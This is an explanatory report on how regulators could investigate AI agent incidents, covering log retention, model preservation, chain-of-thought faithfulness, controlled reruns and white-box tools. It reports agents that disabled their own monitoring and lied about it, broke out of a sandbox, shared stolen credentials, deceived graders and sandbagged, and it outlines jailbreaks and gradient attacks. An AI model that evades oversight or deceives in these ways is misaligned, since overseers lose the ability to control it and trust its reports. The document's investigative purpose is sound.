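By default, OpenAI keeps monitoring logs of API use, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* also sets a 30-day limit for ordinary API traffic. If Anthropic's automated classifiers flag a conversation as breaking its rules, the company can keep the content for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

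The 30 days are a maximum. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not retain prompts and outputs by default, except for its most capable models. An agency therefore can't assume that a month of traffic will be available. It is also most likely to lose the evidence when the safeguards failed completely, since a conversation the filter missed would not have been flagged for longer storage.

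Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the developer does not store their prompts or the model's responses once it has answered. Anthropic may still keep content that its systems flag or that the law requires it to keep. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers to investigate severe risks, but it has to notify the customer in writing first. Withdrawing it would therefore preserve evidence of later activity, not of the original incident.

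In June 2026, Anthropic tried to restrict zero retention by requiring 30-day data storage for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one works. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike the rule but called it essential.

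OpenAI announced a different solution that month. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that automatically looks for misuse across related requests while the content stays on the customer's computers, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI learns the type and severity of an alert but cannot read the conversation.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Anthropic changed its data retention policy in September after businesses complained. The replacement system will keep monitoring data in storage that the customer controls. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic promises eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system is ready. Thirty-day storage remains the general rule for the Fable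 and Mythos models, including version 5.2.

For an investigator, these systems are better than no logs if the customer is honest. The freight company would probably hand over its records, but an attacker with a business account might be able to delete theirs, leaving the developer with little more than an alert. In Ortega's spear-phishing example, the agency obtained the complete log of the attacker's conversations from the developer. It could not count on getting that log under these arrangements.

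The later an incident is discovered, the more likely it is that its records have been deleted. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, lists three incidents from 2026. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm one. These incidents occurred during the developers' own training or testing, where customer retention terms don't apply. But if a customer's agent caused harm and nobody noticed for 72 days, a standard 30-day log would already have been deleted.

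Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers store records for a default period and extend it when an investigation begins. The default would be longer for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account. Longer storage would mean keeping more private conversations. An agency can also demand that a company preserve evidence, as state attorneys general have done, but the agency has to learn of the incident before the records are due to be deleted, which is another reason for requiring notification within 24 hours.

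### Preserving the model and its harness

To rerun the incident, the agency needs the same model, which the developer may have updated since. OpenAI lists some models under dated names, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, and others under undated names, such as gpt-6-astra. If a log contains only an undated name, the agency has to use the developer's change log to work out which version produced the response.

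Developers also retire models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first Anthropic model to go through the full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Under the commitment, an investigator should be able to ask for a retired model years later. The commitment may not cover an experimental version that the company tests briefly and discards, and it applies to the weights but not to the harness, filters or settings.

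The agency needs a copy of the whole system as it was during the incident. For the port incident, this would include the model's weights, the prompts and sampling settings, the harness code, the tool versions, the filters with their thresholds, anything in the agent's memory, and copies of the emails and web pages it read. Investigators would also need a simulated scheduling system, because they can't sensibly repeat the test on working cranes. The developer should calculate a cryptographic hash of each file on the first day. A hash is a short code that changes if the file changes, so the agency can later check that it received the original.

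In the United States, the federal standards institute (NIST), an intelligence agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) have issued voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which includes a practice on collecting and retaining evidence. It advises organisations to preserve model weights and the training, testing and deployment environments to the extent that an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may also add forensic evidence and events in a model's life cycle to its advice on managing logs.

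The October guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and it covers actions that nobody instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that an action caused by a hidden malicious instruction counts as "instructed", so it falls outside the definition of a control incident. On the morning after the port incident, the freight company wouldn't yet know whether a web page had contained such an instruction. It would be safer to preserve everything first and classify the incident later. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to deal with a deactivated model.

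### Evidence held by several parties

Five organisations hold evidence about the port incident, and the developer may not have the largest share.

The freight company has the harness, its instructions to the agent and the list of permissions. It may have the only stored copy of what appeared on screen. When a customer uses Anthropic's computer-use tool, for instance, the customer's systems store the screenshots and files. The browser supplier may have a record of which pages the tool returned, and its own retention policy applies to that data. If the agent ran code in one of OpenAI's hosted containers, which are temporary computing environments, OpenAI deletes the data when the container expires.

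The cloud provider, rather than the developer, may hold the prompts and outputs. Anthropic states that when customers use its models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the data it requires them to retain stays with the cloud provider. But AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept a setting that allows AWS to share data with the developer. An agency should send its request to both the cloud provider and the developer.

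The port has the login records, the network logs and the history of the crane schedule, but it might delete some of these before it learns that an AI agent was involved. In August 2026, CISA published a logging design that should help organisations reconstruct attacks. It wrote the design for federal agencies but encourages operators of critical infrastructure to use it too, as Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports.

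The port and the freight company may be unable to obtain the records they don't hold. The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that a customer's contract with an AI supplier may contain no right to the supplier's help with a forensic investigation. An agency with legal powers may be the only body that can collect all the records. It then has to match them by account, network address and time. If the port's clock is four minutes slow, the cranes will seem to have stopped before the agent logged in.

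### Checking the developer's records

An agency shouldn't rely on the developer's logs alone. They can have gaps because of a technical fault or because the developer never logged a particular component. The developer also has an interest in the outcome of the investigation, and an AI agent with enough access may be able to change the logs.

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal monitoring during routine work and that one had falsely denied doing so, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that, in a separate investigation, an outside forensic firm traced OpenAI agents through a third-party website and found records missing, but could not establish whether the agents had meant to hide their activity. Investigators of the Hugging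 Face attack had to work with altered transcripts.

The best check on the transcript is a record that the agent could not reach. If the transcript shows 12 logins to the crane system and the port recorded 15, the agency knows it has three more to account for. But the agent used an engineer's password, so its logins may look just like the engineer's in the port's log. The log also won't show why the agent connected, so investigators are likely to turn to the chain of thought for that.

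### Chain of thought as evidence

Reasoning text can be very informative. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes a test in which the chain of thought of one of OpenAI's agents showed a plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. But a model can also produce a sensible explanation that has little to do with what caused its action.

For a trace to count as a faithful explanation, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires that the reasoning steps affect the conclusion, that the text disclose every important cause, and that the reasoning be sound. An investigator can do without the last requirement. If the agent used the password because of a foolish inference, the investigator wants to see that inference. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for judging individual traces, allows flawed reasoning to count as faithful if the model really used it.

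Researchers often test whether a trace is complete by planting a cue. They might arrange the examples in a prompt so that the right answer always appears in the same position, or attribute an answer to an authority. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which such cues influenced models that never mentioned them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The models mentioned hints in less than 20% of the cases where they had used them.

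The absence of any mention of an influence in a trace is therefore only weak evidence that there was none. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that hidden instructions influenced the port agent. Assume that the model would mention such an influence 20% of the time if it existed and never if it did not. If the trace contains no mention, the probability of influence falls only to about 44% (0.4 ÷ 0.9). The 20% figure comes from tests with artificial hints, so the true figure for hidden instructions could be quite different.

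Other findings are more encouraging. Reasoning models' chains of thought are more faithful than those of models not trained to reason, and METR argued in 2025 that a chain of thought may be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful" in these tests. Task difficulty also affects how much the reasoning text influences the result. But *Lie to Me* reports that how easily a model can be monitored through its reasoning varies sharply between model families, so an agency can't apply one model's reliability figure to another.

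The investigator should ask for the original reasoning text as well as the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how one can mention something the other leaves out. The way the developer trained the model also matters, because penalising a model for writing about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating, as OpenAI researchers found in 2025.

Reading a reasoning trace more closely won't settle whether it is faithful, because *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) shows that a consistent chain could be either genuine step-by-step reasoning or an explanation after the fact. Researchers distinguish the two by changing a reasoning step so that it no longer fits the original question. If the answer follows the altered step, the model was using its reasoning, but if the answer stays the same, it probably wasn't.

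*Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the prompt instead. Suppose the port agent wrote in its trace that it could use the password because the engineer had shared it with the company. Investigators would add a sentence to the original email saying that the engineer had withdrawn permission, and run the agent many times with and without the sentence. If it logged in about as often either way, permission wasn't the deciding factor, despite the explanation in the trace. Both tests require the original model, so the agency can't run them if the developer has kept only the transcript.

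## Using API access to find what raised the model's capability

Investigators who can rerun the original model through an API can measure how much each part of the setup contributed to the harm. They change one part at a time, run the model many times and count how often the harmful result recurs. Ortega's spear-phishing example lacks this comparison.

### Why the same model can be harmless in one setup and dangerous in another

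A language model on its own only produces text. It can't scan a network or recall last week's failed attempt unless someone connects it to software that can. Six kinds of change are worth testing after an incident.

| Change | Example | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A network scanner | The same task with a weaker tool or none |
| Harness | Memory, and a loop that lets the model try again after a failure | A simple loop with the same tools |
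| Fine-tuning | Further training on a collection of software flaws | The version from before that training |
| More computation per task | A hundred attempts instead of one, or much longer reasoning | A lower limit |
| Expert inputs | A worked example, or a hint about where to look | Messages that a beginner might write |
| Disabled safeguards | A filter that testers have switched off | The same filter switched on |

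Disabling a safeguard usually lets the model use an ability it already has, whereas the other changes can make the model better at the task.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to compare such improvements, which they called "post-training enhancements". They sorted them into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that organise the model's reasoning, now usually part of the harness), methods of choosing between candidate answers, and better fine-tuning data.

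A calculator and a web browser help with different tasks, so Davidson and colleagues compared such tools by estimating how much more computing power a developer would need for training to get the same improvement. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test by itself and 55% with a calculator. If a model without a calculator needs five times as much computing power for training to reach 55%, the calculator's "compute-equivalent gain" is 5.

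Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Researchers taught a model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and used about 20 times as much computation in training, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Teaching the smaller model to use the tools took about 0.1% as much computation as its original training. Giving a model a few solved examples in its prompt required no extra training and produced a gain above 26 on one set of language tests. An agent system had a gain above 10 on a programming test, but used about 80 times as much computation per task.

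Enhancements can also build on one another. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text produced a gain above 67 on mathematics tests. When researchers also had the model generate many solutions and submit the most common answer, the gain on two such tests exceeded 2,000. Both figures are lower bounds, so nobody can calculate exactly how much the voting added, but an investigator who tested only one change at a time could miss an important combined effect.

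These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate, and each gain applies only to a particular test. Developers now routinely train models to use tools and to reason at length, so adding a tool to a current model could have a much larger or smaller effect than the 2023 estimates suggest. An investigator who needs to know the effect of a network scanner has to measure it on the model in question.

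Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computing power of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, which they estimated cost about $50 million to train, 0.01% would be $5,000. Many people besides the developer can therefore make a model more capable after its release. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers leave a "safety buffer" and introduce protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. After an incident, an agency can check whether the buffer was large enough by measuring how much the attacker's additions raised the model's performance.

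### OpenAI's 100-fold result

A more recent measurement followed the Hugging Face attack. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off the safety filters it uses in its products. After the attack, the company built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises computer systems outside its assigned task. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt.

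Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI gives a slightly different account. With the harness and prompt from Codex, its programming agent, the tendency falls to less than 1% of the baseline, which OpenAI measured with the shorter, more generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. A fall to less than 1% is a fall of more than 100-fold, so the two accounts may describe the same experiment, or two experiments with similar results.

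OpenAI does not name the model it tested, give the number of runs or state the two rates. The tendency could have fallen from 50% to 0.4% or from 1% to 0.008%, which would call for very different levels of concern about the research environment. The word "can" may also mean that 100-fold was the best result, not the typical one.

OpenAI also changed the harness and the system prompt together. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, and this instruction alone might have caused most of the combined effect. An agency could find out by testing the model with all four combinations of old or new harness and old or new prompt.

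It is also unclear whether the result applies to the research model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI shut that model down within days of discovering the incident, and *Brief independent investigation* reported that OpenAI's own researchers could no longer query it, so the company may well have used other models. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, because a large drop suggests that its products are much safer than its research environment. An independent rerun would be valuable for both reasons.

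OpenAI found that computation and task difficulty mattered too. The agents had improvised a message board, where agents in separate test runs exchanged files, credentials and advice. Agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join it. OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than customers can buy, to measure the models' maximum ability.

The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. This suggests that agents turned to the board when they were stuck, although the unsolved tasks may have differed in other ways. A better test would replace the unsolved tasks with solvable ones that look similar and see whether agents still join the board.

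OpenAI tested one safeguard without rerunning the agents. Codex has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. OpenAI applied it to saved records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. An agency could do the same with only the transcripts and the reviewing model. However, the reviewer had never refused the agents in those transcripts anything, so investigators would have to rerun the agents to find out whether a refusal would make them give up or look for another way in.

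### What the API has to provide

An ordinary customer account, with the safety filters on and perhaps only a summary of the model's reasoning, is not enough for these experiments.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) recommended that developers build a separate "research API" for trusted outsiders. Bucknall and Trager had reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. Many evaluations at the time required only sending prompts and reading answers. Researchers could tell from these that a model had an ability, but often knew too little about the model to explain why.

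The research API would identify the exact model in use and keep old versions available. It would also return logits, let users control how the model selects each token, and accept fine-tuning jobs. Bucknall and Trager also wanted access to "model families", related models that differ in one respect, such as size or the amount of fine-tuning. An investigator could use a family to test the effect of training without looking inside the model. If a version from early in training never breaks into other systems and a later one often does, the training between them probably caused the change.

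Charnock and colleagues later proposed three levels of access for outside evaluators. AL1 is black-box access with basic information, AL2 is grey-box access with more information, and AL3 is white-box access with detailed information. Even AL1 gives evaluators much more than customers get, including the ability to turn safety filters on and off and versions of the model that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. They think developers could clearly provide AL2 today.

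They designed the levels for testing models before release. The table compares them with what an incident investigation needs.

| What investigators need | Why they need it | Lowest level that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact snapshot | A later version may no longer have the fault | Not a separate item at any level |
| The original harness | The model may be harmless without it | AL1 for the system prompt and tools, AL3 for the harness design |
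| A switch for each safeguard | They can find out which safeguard failed | AL1 for the switches, AL2 for the filters' responses |
| Raw chain of thought | They can tell a refusal from a failed attempt | AL1 |
| Logits | They can measure some tendencies with fewer runs | AL2 for token probabilities, AL3 for full logits |
| Fine-tuning | They can test the effect of further training | AL2 |
| High rate limits | They need thousands of runs | Not a separate item at any level |

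An agency that demanded only AL2 could fail to get the design of the harness and could spend weeks testing the wrong version of the model. To avoid testing the wrong version, the developer should return a version identifier with every response, which the agency can compare with the hash of the preserved snapshot. The agency also needs the harness as working code, because a description may leave out details such as how many lines of a web page reach the model.

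Rate limits can determine whether an experiment is possible. If investigators run four setups 1,000 times each, and an agent calls the model 50 times in each run, they need 200,000 calls. That would take 100 days if the developer allowed only 2,000 calls a day.

Logits can reduce the number of runs investigators need. Suppose they replay a transcript and stop just before the agent typed the command that began a break-in. The command consists of three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 in turn. From that point, the model would write this exact command 18% of the time (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9). Investigators can calculate this from a single pass through the model, but they would need hundreds of runs to estimate it by counting.

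This works best for short, predictable actions. The agent could have started the same break-in with a differently worded command, so 18% may be too low. If the agent normally reasons before it acts, the probability also depends on that reasoning. Investigators would have to generate many pieces of reasoning and average the probabilities, which reduces the saving.

If the attacker fine-tuned the model, the agency can compare the model before and after to see how much the training helped. The agency can also do its own fine-tuning to find out what a better-prepared attacker might achieve. It should keep the two exercises separate, because the second is useful for preventing future incidents but doesn't show how this one happened.

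The agency also needs enough time. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations before release, according to Charnock and colleagues, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Evaluators with so little time usually can't build new tests or repeat failed ones. A developer can cite a release date as a reason to limit a pre-release evaluation, but not to limit an investigation after an incident.

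### Rerunning the incident

Before running anything, investigators have to decide which event to count. In the port incident, they could count the runs in which the cranes stop or the runs in which the agent logs in with the engineer's password. The login is the better choice because the port's own software also affects whether the cranes stop. Investigators should count the logins in the replica's own records, since OpenAI found that the models involved in the Hugging Face attack had sometimes tried to deceive automated graders.

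The replica must also be isolated from real systems. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they exploited flaws in that service to get out. Investigators who rerun a model known to break out should not connect the replica to any service that a working network also uses.

They then run the complete original setup many times. If the agent uses the password in 30% of runs, they can measure each change against that baseline. If it never does, either the event was rare or the replica lacks something that mattered, such as one of the emails.

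The next step is to change one factor at a time. Replacing a factor is usually better than removing it. Without a browser, for example, the port agent can't look for unloading slots, so investigators would learn little if it never used the password. They could instead give it a browser that returns saved copies of the original pages, with the suspicious page replaced by a harmless one.

Taking a tool away can make the behaviour worse. OpenAI found that its models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty. In May 2026, an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not open linked Google Drive files because it had no internet access, so it tried to get online by attacking the package service. An investigator who disconnected the port agent's browser might therefore see more misuse of passwords and wrongly conclude that the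 browser had been a safeguard.

Changing one factor at a time can also make a factor that mattered look irrelevant. Suppose the password appeared both in an old email and in a shared document. If investigators delete only one, the agent can still find the password in the other. The success rate barely changes whichever one they delete, so neither source seems to matter. Investigators have to delete both to see that the agent relied on them.

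Testing every combination soon takes a large number of runs. Six factors that can each be present or absent give 64 setups (2 to the power of 6), or 64,000 runs at 1,000 runs per setup. Investigators can reasonably start with the full setup and six versions that each lack one factor, which takes 7,000 runs. They can then test combinations of the factors that made a difference and any that might substitute for each other.

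Investigators should mix the runs from different setups instead of finishing one setup before starting the next. Otherwise, a change to the developer's servers halfway through could look like the effect of a tool. Anyone who judges unclear transcripts shouldn't know which setup produced them.

Investigators also have to check the runs in which the model didn't carry out the attack. The UK AI Security Institute found refusals and faults in the use of tools when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its own tests for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. A run that failed because a scanner crashed isn't evidence that the model can't carry out the attack. Investigators should decide in advance which faults disqualify a run, because otherwise they could easily discard only the results they dislike.

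### A worked example with two factors

The numbers in this example are invented. Someone has used a model to break into a company's server. The attacker had connected a network-scanning tool to the model and had used a guardrail bypass (a jailbreak). Investigators build a copy of the server and run the attack 1,000 times in each of four setups, with these rates of success:

| | Without guardrail bypass | With guardrail bypass |
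|---|---|---|
| Without tool | 2% | 12% |
| With tool | 10% | 60% |

On its own, the tool adds 8 percentage points to the plain model's 2%, and the bypass adds 10. If the effects simply added up, the model would succeed in 20% of runs with both (2 + 8 + 10). It actually succeeds in 60%. The additional 40 points are the interaction between the two factors:

60 − 10 − 12 + 2 = 40

Suppose an investigator instead started with the full setup and removed one factor at a time. Without the tool, success falls from 60% to 12%, a loss of 48 points. Without the bypass, it falls to 10%, a loss of 50. These losses add up to 98 points, although the total rise from the plain model was only 58. The 40 points from the interaction are counted twice because they disappear when either factor is removed.

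In 1953, Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a total like this fairly among the members of a group. The investigator adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and notes how much each raises the rate. A factor's share is the average increase it produces across all the orders.

- The tool adds 8 points if it comes first (from 2% to 10%) and 48 if it comes second (from 12% to 60%). Its share is (8 + 48) ÷ 2 = 28 points.
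- The bypass adds 10 points if it comes first (from 2% to 12%) and 50 if it comes second (from 10% to 60%). Its share is (10 + 50) ÷ 2 = 30 points.

The shares add up to the full 58 points. Each is the factor's effect on the plain model plus half of the interaction, which the method splits equally because it treats the factors alike. But nobody has measured a separate 20-point contribution from either factor.

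The attack succeeds in 60% of runs when the attacker has both the tool and the bypass, but in only 10% with the tool alone and 12% with the bypass alone. The attacker's high chance of success therefore depended on having both, and it would be misleading to call either one "the cause".

The size of the interaction also depends on how investigators measure it. The tool makes success five times as likely with or without the bypass (from 2% to 10%, or from 12% to 60%), and the bypass makes it six times as likely with or without the tool. If investigators measure these effects as ratios, the factors don't interact, since 2% × 5 × 6 = 60%. One would expect this if an attack had two stages and each factor helped with a different one. An agency should therefore publish all four rates, because readers who saw only "a 40-point interaction" might think the tool and the bypass worked together in some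 special way.

When choosing a remedy, the agency might reasonably concentrate on the guardrails, because the developer controls them, even if the scanner accounted for more of the increase in capability. Security teams may use the same scanner every day to protect their own networks, and the attacker could probably download another one.

### How many runs are enough

Because a model's results vary from run to run, every rate is an estimate. With 1,000 runs per setup, the 95% margin of error for the interaction in the example is about 4 points, so the true figure is probably between 36 and 44 points. With 100 runs per setup, the margin grows to about 13 points. Investigators could still tell that the interaction was large, but they couldn't estimate its size precisely.

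Smaller differences are harder to establish. The bypass's share is 2 points larger than the tool's, but even with 1,000 runs per setup, the margin of error on this difference is almost 3 points. The agency could say that both factors mattered a great deal, but not which mattered more.

Investigators need to be particularly careful when an event never happens. Suppose they install a new filter, run the attack 100 times and see no successes. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p) to the power of n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

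(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is approximately 3/n. If 100 runs produce no event, the upper bound on the rate is about 3%. With 3,000 runs, it is about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a million attempts would still produce about 1,000 successes.

The same rule gives the number of runs needed to confirm OpenAI's 100-fold result. If a model compromised outside systems in 10% of baseline runs, a 100-fold reduction would lower the rate to 0.1%. Investigators would need about 3,000 runs without a compromise to show that the rate was no higher than that. If the baseline were 50%, about 600 would be enough. Without the baseline and the number of runs, outsiders can't tell how firmly OpenAI has established the result.

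The rule assumes the runs are independent. The agents in the Hugging Face attack shared tools and stolen credentials, so a discovery by one could change what many others did. A thousand agents connected to one message board are in some respects more like one run than a thousand independent runs. Investigators who want to study such a group have to restart the whole group many times, which costs far more than restarting one agent.

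### Where reruns can mislead

Outside systems change after an incident. Hugging Face had replaced some of the stolen credentials before OpenAI contacted it, and OpenAI reported the flaws in the package service to the company that makes it. A rerun against the repaired systems could fail even if the model behaved exactly as before. Investigators need the old software with its flaws, and stand-ins for every website and service that the agents used. They can replay the saved messages from other agents, but these don't include replies to new messages, so a rerun will become less realistic as it diverges from the original.

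A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rate of deception in evaluations might not have reflected its behaviour elsewhere. A replica port with three invented employees and no old emails would be easy to recognise as a test. Investigators can look for remarks about testing in the chain of thought, although a lack of such remarks doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise the test. They can also make the replica more or less realistic and check whether the behaviour they are studying becomes more or less frequent.

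If a model recognizes that it is being tested, the effect may not lower every rate by the same proportion, which makes setups harder to compare. For example, a harmless replacement for a tool might look artificial and reveal the test, and the rate would then fall for a reason unrelated to the tool. Incidents that began in an evaluation, as the Hugging Face attack did, are easier to study in this respect because the original setting was also a test. Investigators should reproduce that setting as it was, including its artificial features.

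The hardest problem is distinguishing capability from propensity. Capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get its best performance, and propensity is how often it does something in a given situation. A model that breaks into a system in 2% of runs may be barely able to do so, or it may be very good at it but rarely try.

In the invented example, the success rate depends on both the model's skill and its willingness to comply, so the bypass may have added no skill. To check, investigators could repeat the runs without the bypass, using a version of the model that was not trained to refuse harmful requests, with the filters switched off. If this version also succeeds in about 60% of runs with the tool, the bypass probably only removed the restrictions. If it succeeds in only 30%, the attacker's input may also have included useful technical guidance. The comparison is imperfect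 because the two versions were trained differently and may also differ in skill.

If an agent acted without an attacker directing it, investigators can ask the model directly to carry out the harmful action in the replica. If the model breaks in during 80% of runs when instructed to, but only 2% when given an ordinary task, it has the capability, and something in its training, instructions or circumstances usually keeps the model from using it.

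OpenAI's 100-fold result concerns the model's propensity to attack outside systems. The production harness and system prompt reduced that propensity but probably left most of the model's hacking skill intact. Running the same model with a different prompt could remove much of the protection. A developer could therefore cite such a result in a national security case as evidence that its safeguards work, but not that the model is incapable of an attack.

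## What white-box access adds

Investigators can rerun a model through an API to learn which inputs and tools made an incident possible, but not how the model processed them. Suppose the agent in the port incident had read an email saying that the engineer's password was private. The model may never have connected this warning with the login, or it may have made the connection and logged in anyway. The transcript could look the same in both cases, but the developer would have to fix different things. With white-box access, investigators can look inside the model for evidence of which one happened.

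Casper and colleagues made the general case for white-box access in 2024. They argued that black-box testers can prove that a failure exists but cannot rule out others, and that explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often wrong about the cause. Testers who can see a model's internals can search for failures more efficiently, study what the model represents, and look for abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. Casper and colleagues reviewed existing research and did not run their own comparison, and some of their best evidence on attacks came from image-recognition systems.

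### Weights

A model's weights are useful mainly because investigators can use them to calculate everything else, including activations and gradients, without the developer's rate limits or filters. The weights themselves are billions of numbers, and nobody can find out why an agent used a password by reading them. Investigators can also compare them with the weights of other models, which helps to establish whether they have the right model and what the developer changed after the incident.

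*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows how useful it could be to compare a model with the one it was made from. A team at the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations gave auditors five altered models and asked which were sandbagging. The auditors wrongly accused one model, Yew, because it seemed fairly large but had suspiciously poor results. Yew was an exact copy of a small model, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors had the weights, but the rules forbade them to work out which model Yew came from. An agency would have no such rule, and comparing Yew with the small model would have exposed the padding.

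### Activations

To study activations, investigators replay the transcript, record the model's intermediate values and use a tool to interpret them. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from examples with known answers. For the port incident, investigators could collect passages in which a password belongs to the reader or to somebody else. They would train a probe to tell the two apart, then apply it to the activations from just before the agent logged in.

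A high score from the probe for "somebody else's password" would suggest that the model had that information and used the password anyway. Investigators could use the same method on the question EchoLeak left open, whether the model had mistaken hidden instructions for a user's request. A low score is harder to interpret because the probe may be poor. Casper and colleagues point out that if no classifier could find a piece of information in a model's activations, this would be good evidence that the model wasn't acting on it, but an investigator can only try some of the possible classifiers.

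Taylor and colleagues' auditors used probes meant to detect deception. One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, imitated a weaker model on many tests so well that the auditors found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. The probes gave Cedar raised scores on many of those tests, but they also reacted to harmless habits that the opposing team had trained into some models, such as a fondness for double negatives. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them and reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". An agency that first tries a probe during an investigation could easily be just as unsure whether to trust it.

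Investigators have several other ways to read activations. The logit lens applies the model's final step to an earlier layer, which shows what word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers work out what a feature means from the texts that activate it.

All these tools show what was present in the model when it acted. To find out whether a pattern affected the action, investigators have to change that pattern and run the model again. They can do this by steering, which means adding a pattern to the activations or removing one. If the port agent stopped using the password when investigators strengthened the pattern for "somebody else's property", that would be much better evidence of the pattern's effect than a probe score alone.

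### Gradients

Gradients can help investigators find which part of the input influenced an output. They choose an output, such as the command the port agent used to log in, and calculate how sensitive its probability is to each word the model had read. This ranks the parts of the input without rerunning the agent once for every passage they might delete. If a sentence from a web page ranks highest, they can rerun the agent without that sentence first.

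Like tests that remove one factor at a time, the ranking can miss a cause that had a substitute, such as a password that was in both an email and a shared document. Let *a* and *b* stand for how much of each source is legible to the model, from 0 (blank) to 1 (intact), and suppose the chance that the agent finds the password is:

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

The gradient with respect to *a* is 1 − b. In the original incident *b* was 1, so this gradient is 0, and the gradient for *b* is 0 for the same reason. The ranking therefore gives neither source any credit, although the agent could not have logged in if investigators had blanked out both. Investigators can use the ranking to decide which reruns to do first, but it can't replace them.

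Investigators can also use gradients to search for new inputs that cause the same failure. This helps them judge whether the developer's fix works in general or only against the prompt in the log. The search is harder for text than for images, as Casper and colleagues explain, because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a word slightly different. Attack programs therefore use gradients to estimate which word substitutions would help. The resulting strings often look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to try.

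Attackers don't always need the target's weights for this. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 on openly available models, then tried them on the private ones. An agency with only API access could do the same, but the attacks might not carry over.

Investigators can also alter the activations directly instead of searching for an input that triggers the failure. Casper and colleagues recommend this for failures that are hard to trigger, such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training. However, this may produce an internal state that no real message would cause. A failure found this way is a good reason to keep looking for an input, but it isn't proof that the model would fail in use.

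### Fine-tuning

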